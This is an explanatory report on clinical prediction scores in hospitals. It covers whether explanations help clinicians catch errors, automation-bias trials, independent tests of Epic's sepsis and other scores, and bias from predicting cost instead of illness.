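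As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but someone looking at one patient often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and relies on unsupported intuition. In the invented list, lactate's place at the top looks right to a doctor because she knows that a high lactate is a bad sign. But she has no way of knowing whether it should have added 1.2 or 0.6, and at 0.6 the patient's risk would be 20% instead of 31%.

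Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that the reasons given for an AI prediction may not be the real ones. They describe the usual method as fitting a second, simpler model to the outputs of the opaque one. The simpler model can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A user who accepts its reasons therefore gains what they call "ersatz understanding". They also warned that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that a simple story can make users overconfident.

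This argument applies only partly to SHAP. For tree models, software can compute the values exactly from the model itself, without fitting a second one. But three numbers leave out most of what the model does. In the invented case, the list doesn't show that lactate and the antibiotic order count for more together than apart. Anyone who subtracted the antibiotic's 0.9 to estimate the risk without that information would get 15%, while the model gives 13%. The gap is small here, but it grows as inputs depend more on one another.

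Both groups of critics would rather have evidence of performance. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe without knowing the details of the trials because they trust the regulator and the experts who examined the results. Babic and colleagues would put more effort into clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let users see how the output changes when they vary the inputs. But for rationing decisions, such as choosing who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they prefer a model that people can read, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

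### Why a list may still be worth having

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself. If software highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But entries in a health record have clear meanings, so a clinician who sees the patient's glucose and body mass index on the list may be able to judge whether the output is sensible.

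A list of contributing factors is most helpful for catching absurd values. If someone types a lactate of 42 instead of 4.2, the error will probably appear at the top of the list, where a doctor can spot it immediately. A plain display of every input with its value and time would also show the mistake, without any Shapley values. The ranking saves the doctor time when the model has dozens of inputs, provided the error raises the score.

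The reply is weaker for plausible mistakes, because a doctor who knows what glucose is may still not know how much it should count toward the score. Cinà and colleagues also have a wider use in mind, in which clinicians report odd explanations and developers look for a fault that affects many patients. A doctor who notices that "antibiotic ordered" keeps appearing near the top of the list could raise a useful question about the model's design, even if she can't tell whether today's score is wrong.

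Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. But a colleague can answer a follow-up question, and other doctors learn over the years how good her judgement is. The same article cites a study in which explanation software produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

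Clinicians tend to ask for more than a list of factors. In the interviews that shaped AICare, they rejected models that gave only a static score because the score lacked the "narrative context" of the disease, and they wanted to check how a patient's condition had changed over time. They also told Zhu and colleagues that they would like suggestions for follow-up tests, and links to guidelines when a factor seemed to move the score in the wrong direction.

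Zhu and colleagues then compared how 16 clinicians worked with and without AICare. Senior clinicians used the list and the graphs to challenge the system's reasoning and took slightly longer over their cases, while junior ones used the display to organise their own analysis. On average, the clinicians felt less mental strain and more confidence with AICare, but their accuracy was about the same. Babic and colleagues had warned about this kind of rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy. With only 16 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The researchers had also built the system they were testing.

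### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experimenters can test whether clinicians catch errors by planting some. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues did this with drug alerts in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They gave 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training nine invented patients, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. Every list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software correctly warned about that drug in three cases. In another three it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one, and in the remaining three it gave no alerts.

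| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts therefore produced both forms of automation bias: more missed dangers and more safe drugs withheld.

Hidden reasoning can't explain this result, because each alert gave its reason and the students could open a standard drug reference from it. The researchers had also told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Giving the students a reason and an easy way to test it was not enough. QRISK2 is a close parallel, since any GP could have checked the faulty score against the public website.

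*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether an explanation helps people notice a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

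Each participant assessed two patients without AI, to set a baseline, and six with an AI prediction. The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see an explanation and 231 to see none.

The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model. For a biased model, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of elderly patients, so a clinician could in principle have used it to spot the fault.

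Participants were right about 73% of the time without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Ordinary models raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and by 4.4 points with one. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues report that explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

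This is the strongest evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, but it comes from heatmaps, not lists of factors. To see the fault, a doctor had to notice colour on the bones and work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. A list would have put "age 84" at the top, which is much easier to read. It might not have raised suspicion, though, because older people do get pneumonia more often and the list would not show that age had counted for far too much.

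Results with other image explanations are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the second gain was not significant. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Senoner and coauthors in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions than AI predictions alone. Those radiologists were also more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

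*Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about Ghassemi's work, describes an experiment that used something closer to a factor list. People shown a model with a clear formula for weighing its inputs were less likely to catch its obvious errors. The participants were members of the public estimating the prices of flats, so the result may not hold for doctors, but it suggests that more detail can distract people from asking whether the answer makes sense.

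*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which researchers secretly shuffled the list of factors contributing to an AI-recommended insulin dose, then showed clinicians the dose and the shuffled list. Because the list was the faulty part, this design can show whether clinicians notice a nonsensical list, but not whether an accurate list helps them catch a wrong dose.

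### Training, citations and warnings

Many hospitals and regulators hope that training will protect clinicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, enrolled 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggested diagnoses. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to half of the doctors.

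NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

The 14-point gap overstates the harm from following wrong advice, because the other group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. The trial had no group working without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the gap each kind of advice caused. It also had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

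A wrong answer may be more persuasive when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

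Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so physicians who already favored the model's answer may have read its citation more generously. Even so, physicians could not reliably tell when an apparently relevant source supported a wrong answer, which is a problem for anyone hoping that supporting evidence will expose errors. Convincing citations also encouraged physicians to accept correct answers, which explains much of the overall gain.

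Clinicians did better when the screen gave them a reason to doubt a particular answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with ChatGPT suggestions, three of them wrong. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

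The traffic light showed the physicians where to look, which a list of reasons does not do. It helps only if the other models don't make the same mistake. They may catch errors a researcher planted more reliably than errors language models make naturally, because models trained on similar text may make the same errors.

### From written cases to a busy ward

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a good product. In the two ChatGPT trials, the physicians given planted errors saw them in three of their six cases, and the alerts were wrong in half of Lyell's cases with decision support. Total harm depends on both how often a tool is wrong and how often people follow its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings.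 Pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12 of those 120 readings, or 0.2% of all readings.

Ward scores are less accurate than that. In the sepsis example at the start, about five of every six alerts were false. Nurses and doctors who see so many false alarms learn to discount them, so a wrongly high score on a ward may do more harm by wasting their attention than by misleading them. A wrongly low score is more like the software that gave no alert in Lyell's experiment. Staff have no reason to look again, and they may never open the list of factors for a patient in the green band.

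Other differences could bias the results in either direction. Participants in an experiment know that no real patient will suffer, which may make them less careful. They also can't examine the patient or ask a nurse who has been with her all night, and no pharmacist reviews their prescriptions afterwards, so more errors may go uncaught than in practice. On the other hand, the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and knew that researchers would mark their answers, whereas a doctor covering several wards may spend only a few seconds on a score.

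Being busy may matter less than one would expect, at least for alerts. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some cases and made other cases longer and more complicated, and neither change significantly affected how often wrong alerts misled them. But one interruption per case in a quiet simulation is less demanding than a night shift.

The effect also occurs in actual care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The computer's reading normally appears on the same page as the tracing, so a clinician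 who can read an ECG can check the label against it.

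## What did independent tests of Epic's built-in scores find?

Unlike a computer's reading of an ECG, a sepsis score has no tracing to check it against, so researchers have to test it by comparing thousands of scores with what later happened to the patients. They have done this for several of Epic's scores, most often the one for sepsis. They found that the first version of the sepsis score ranked patients much less accurately than Epic had reported. The second version is clearly better, but in a test at four health systems, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

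### The first version and who could see inside it

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It was a penalised logistic regression, meaning that its weights were kept small during fitting so that it would not learn chance patterns in the training data. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests, medicines and procedures, and the software typically produced a new score every 15 minutes. The training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

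Epic trained the model to predict which patients the hospital would later bill for sepsis. The company counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

An analyst with the weights could, in principle, have recomputed any score. Epic said in 2021 that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training on a company website, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A doctor would therefore have had to ask an administrator with access to the formula, and a researcher at a hospital without Epic's software could not have looked it up.

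Some of Epic's accuracy figures became public. In the magazine CAP Today in 2019, Aquino cited an Epic report that gave a positive predictive value of 16% at an alert threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of the Epic Sepsis Model in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

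The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At a threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who responded to each patient's first alert would have assessed about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would have had no alert. The predictive value was also lower than the 16% in Epic's report, even though the Michigan threshold was higher, which normally raises predictive value.

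Many of the 22 patients were already getting treatment. Healthcare Innovation reported that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. An alert was most likely to matter for these patients. NEJM Journal Watch reported that nearly 7,000 patients had alerts, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 patients with alerts for each patient in this group.

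Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic objected to the researchers' threshold. The company said the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending doctors and nurses. The objection is partly valid for the results in the table, because a higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, though it would also have missed more of the 66 patients with sepsis. It does not apply to the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

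### What counts as sepsis

The more serious disagreement was about how Epic defined the sepsis its model was trained to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected to the definition for two reasons. First, it relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to who had sepsis because hospitals and departments bill differently. Second, it dated sepsis from the clinician's first action, so Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

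Suppose a patient has pneumonia and failing kidneys, but her doctors miss the sepsis and the hospital bills only for pneumonia. A test that relies on billing codes counts her as a patient without sepsis, so if the model gives her a low score, the test counts that score as correct. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely on signs such as organ failure.

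Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, and later evidence supports him on this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Others could therefore reproduce Epic's number if they defined sepsis as Epic did. The Michigan definition is more useful on a ward, though, because a nurse gains most from a warning about a patient whose sepsis the team would otherwise miss.

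Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the results. They compared one set of scores from Epic's second version, covering 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston, with three standard definitions. The definition behind Medicare's quality reporting identified 2,366 cases and gave an AUROC of 0.94. The CDC's surveillance definition identified 3,881 cases and gave 0.85. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research and the one Epic used to train the second version, identified 5,832 cases and gave 0.89. A vendor or a critic could therefore accurately quote either 0.94 or 0.85 for the same software and the same patients.

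### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Dating sepsis from the clinician's first action causes a further problem when the inputs include the clinician's own orders. An invented case shows how.

At 2:00 a doctor finds a patient flushed and breathing fast, and suspects sepsis. At 2:05 she orders blood cultures and an antibiotic, and both orders appear in the record immediately. At 2:15 the sepsis model runs. In its training data, patients with antibiotic orders had sepsis more often than other patients, so the order has a positive weight. The patient's vital signs and blood tests alone give a sum of −4.0, or a risk of 1.8%. The antibiotic order adds 1.5 to the sum, which raises the risk to 7.6%, above the alert threshold of 6%. The software then alerts the doctor, who had already suspected sepsis and ordered the antibiotic ten minutes earlier.

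At 4:00 a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who studies the records a year later will see an alert at 2:15 and sepsis at 4:00, and may count the alert as a correct warning that came an hour and 45 minutes early.

A score can look very accurate this way without containing any medical information of its own. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients who go on to meet the criteria for sepsis and for 10% of those who don't. A model that only checked whether an antibiotic order existed would have an AUROC of 0.85. If the researcher used only scores from before the orders, every patient would have the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

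A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), ran this kind of test on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used scores that the hospital's software had already produced for about 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Because clinicians may recognise and treat sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition, the team varied the time at which they stopped counting scores.

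The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* reports that Epic's sepsis score had an AUROC of 0.87 when scores from the whole stay were included. The AUROC dropped to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before the first order for a blood culture. With a stricter cut-off that excluded scores from after any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, it was 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

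Any score would lose some accuracy under this test, because it excludes the obviously ill patients, and those whom nobody yet suspects are the hardest to rank. But a fall from 0.87 to about 0.5 makes the score useless to clinicians as an early warning. A doctor who saw "antibiotic ordered" among the inputs could have guessed at the problem but could not have measured it from her own patients.

### The rest of Epic's scores

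Sepsis was the worst case among Epic's main clinical scores. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, gathered the outside tests that journals had published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. The abstract puts the number of sites at 34 and the results section at 40. For five scores there were enough studies to calculate an average:

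| Score | Studies | Average AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, which does not conflict with its failure to beat NEWS at Yale. The readmission score fell slightly short of Epic's figure. Two other scores had one outside test each and did well. A score for intensive-care mortality reached 0.89, against Epic's 0.90, and one predicting which emergency patients would need a bed reached 0.84. Patel and colleagues' conclusion that no Epic tool exceeded 0.79 is therefore true only of the five averages.

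Part of the gap for end-of-life care comes from the choice of patients. The score had an AUROC of 0.82 in 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in the other two studies, which covered only people with cancer. Ranking patients is harder when all of them are seriously ill. The readmission score's AUROC also varied with the patients studied, from 0.76 at one Duke hospital to 0.51 among 467 patients taking antibiotics at home after discharge.

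The sepsis average also draws on only three studies. Two came from the University of Michigan, and the third supplied nine of the eleven sets of results. The average excludes Cull's 0.83 and uses 0.62 for Kamran's study instead of 0.87 or 0.47. Other defensible choices could have raised or lowered it.

The differences between hospitals are more informative than any average. Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93% of the variation in each score's results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the nine-hospital study, which covered more than 800,000 encounters. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across those hospitals, so a hospital that bought the model based on its average performance could have got predictions little better than chance. The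 AUROC was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and highest at two where fewer than 5% did.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model adapts to each hospital's data and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advised customers to validate and customise its models.

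The reply is accurate about the studies, but many hospitals were still using the older model. Wong and colleagues report Epic's count for August 2025, when 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The old results were still the relevant ones for patients at those organisations using the first version.

For validation, Epic cites the 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues. Wong also led the 2021 test. The second version, from 2022, is a boosted-tree model that selects from 66 features and can be retrained on a hospital's own past patients. It predicts Sepsis-3, which requires signs of infection and worsening organ function, instead of a billing code. Hospitals replaced a regression that an administrator could write out with a model that nobody can work through by hand, and in this case accuracy improved.

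The researchers followed 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland, starting when each site switched to the new model. They set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
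| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and predictive values between 7% and 14%. The new model did better at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so its scores reflect more than what doctors already suspected.

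The thresholds in the table show why one hospital cannot copy another's settings. A score of 20 would have raised an alert at Michigan but would have been well below the threshold at Emory.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

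Sepsis-3 has some of the same problem as billing codes. It counts an infection only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody tested or treated is counted as not having sepsis. Staff at these hospitals also saw the alerts, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later confirmed it, which would make the model look better than it was. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old model.

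Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues found that, under the Sepsis-3 definition, accuracy did not drop when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order lactate early, so the score may still depend partly on their suspicion.

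The 0.89 is also partly due to easy cases. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The predictive values so far count each patient once, no matter how many scores the patient received. Half of the patients at Michigan received 93 or more scores. Nurses respond to individual alerts, and the predictive value per alert is much lower.

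The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The hospitals ran the second version without local retraining and hid its scores from staff. To count by patient, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had it. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked, for every hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

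The gap exists partly because counting by patient relies on knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. Researchers look only at the eight hours before that time, so they don't count false alarms from earlier in the patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overburdening staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an alert too early, and the silence covered the hours when a warning would have been useful. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. Both findings can be true, so a hospital has to test its silencing rule along with the model.

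The per-alert results at Wong's four sites were better than those at Tufts, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, and so may the method. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when most cases appear. Even at Wong's sites, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within 12 hours.

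### Whether the alerts help patients

A model with many false alarms could still be worth having if it saved lives, but the evidence that Epic's does is thin. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert from the first version of Epic's model. But they compared periods before and after the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes.

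Such a comparison can show a lower death rate even when nobody has been saved, a concern Dutta and colleagues raise about Cull's result. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe sepsis cases in one year, and 20 of those patients die. The next year it has the same number of severe cases and deaths, but staff look harder for sepsis and also record 50 patients with mild cases, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%.

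*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) had a similar design and more modest results. It covered about 600,000 visits by children to two emergency departments. Its abstract does not name the vendor, so the findings may not apply to Epic. The model's accuracy in practice was below the vendor's figures, as with Epic's first adult model. After the alert went live, children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Their time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

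Among children with sepsis, deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits with recorded sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%, so part of the improvement may come from counting milder cases. The alert led nurses and doctors to meet at the bedside, which may have helped children even though the alert's score was less accurate than advertised.

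### What Epic's documents told customers

A hospital that wants to judge a score before switching it on starts with the vendor's documents. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 guidelines on what such documents should contain into a list of 220 items, then checked the documents for 12 of Epic's models against it. The typical document covered 39% of the items.

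A vendor is unlikely to cover all 220 items, and Epic's documents did include most of those that many guidelines request. A customer could learn more easily how Epic had built a model than whether it worked at other hospitals. At least half of the documents could have provided more information on reliability, including external validation, and on fairness.

Four years later, outsiders still had trouble getting Epic's accuracy figures. Patel and colleagues took them from documents on a website that requires a customer's login. Wong and colleagues give Epic's AUROC for the second sepsis model as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

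### Who can repeat these tests

Most hospitals with predictive AI told ONC that they had checked some models for accuracy. But Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without validating them internally. Both claims can be true, since a hospital can evaluate some models and not others, or evaluate a model only after its alerts have gone live.

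Most published tests come from large academic centres, such as Michigan, Yale, Duke and Stanford, and a few come from public hospitals like Denver Health. These institutions have researchers who can extract years of scores and outcomes from a database, and they have enough patients. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters to retrain the second sepsis model, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000.

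Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 11,215 encounters and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. At that rate, a rural hospital of similar size working on its own would need almost three years to collect 35,000 encounters. If it tested the model on the 51 or so sepsis cases it had in five and a half months and found a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. Mass General Brigham's small hospitals did not face this problem because the system trained one model for all nine of its hospitals.

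Checking for bias takes even more patients, because the analyst has to divide them into groups. After accounting for how common sepsis was in each group, Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second version worked disproportionately badly for patients of any age, sex, race or ethnicity. But their 227,091 encounters included only 198 Asian patients with sepsis, 30 of them at MetroHealth, the site with the most encounters.

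Age differences are easier to detect. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of stays by those under 34 and about 32% of stays by those over 69. A nurse on a ward for older people would see a much higher rate of false alarms than the hospital average.

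## Can a clinician tell what a score or alert was built to do?

Clinicians usually can't tell from the screen what a score or alert was built to do. A score can use the right inputs, calculate correctly and predict its target well, and still mislead a clinician who thinks the target is something else. Billing codes caused this kind of problem in Epic's first sepsis score. Other products have had a wider gap between the label and the target, and in one case a drug company funded it.

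### A score that predicted bills

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The product covered 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. Health systems wanted to find people who were going to get sick, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

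Cost can understate illness, though it is a convenient stand-in because sick people use more care and insurers already have the bills. A patient who can't get to a clinic, or whose doctor doesn't refer her to a specialist, runs up smaller bills than an equally sick patient who gets that care. In the United States, Black patients have less access to care, and less money is spent on them.

Patients with equal scores can then differ in how ill they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more. A white patient qualifies with six conditions, but a Black patient needs eight. A Black patient with six has a predicted cost of $9,000 and gets no extra help. All three predictions could be exactly correct. The model can produce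 this result without race as an input, because past bills already reflect the difference in access to care.

In the real data, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share to 46.5%, but that figure does not come from a hospital that had switched to a different score.

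Comparing the scores with patients' health rather than their costs, separately for Black and white patients, exposed the problem. Checking the inputs or the arithmetic would not have exposed it, and neither would an ordinary performance check, because the software predicted costs accurately. Any large hospital that used the product could have made this comparison, since it had the diagnoses and test results as well as the scores. The vendor could have made it with data from its clients, but outside researchers published the result.

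A doctor could not have found the pattern from her own patients. But if the column had been labeled "predicted cost" instead of "risk", she could have questioned the rationale without any data, because she would know patients who were very ill but rarely saw a doctor.

### NarxCare's exposure scores

American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and many require doctors to look a patient up before prescribing one. Clinicians and other authorised users such as pharmacists made 1.4 billion of these queries in 2023, according to the Medscape article *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025). More than 20 states use Bamboo Health's NarxCare, which turns a patient's prescription history into scores. An EHR can show these scores beside the patient's vital signs.

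Bamboo Health publishes a good deal about how the scores work. Three of them, the Narx Scores, cover opioids (labelled "narcotics"), sedatives and stimulants. The software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from two months to two years. It then ranks each count from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state, averages the four periods and takes a weighted average. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) works through one patient's opioid score:

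| Item | Average rank | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **504** |

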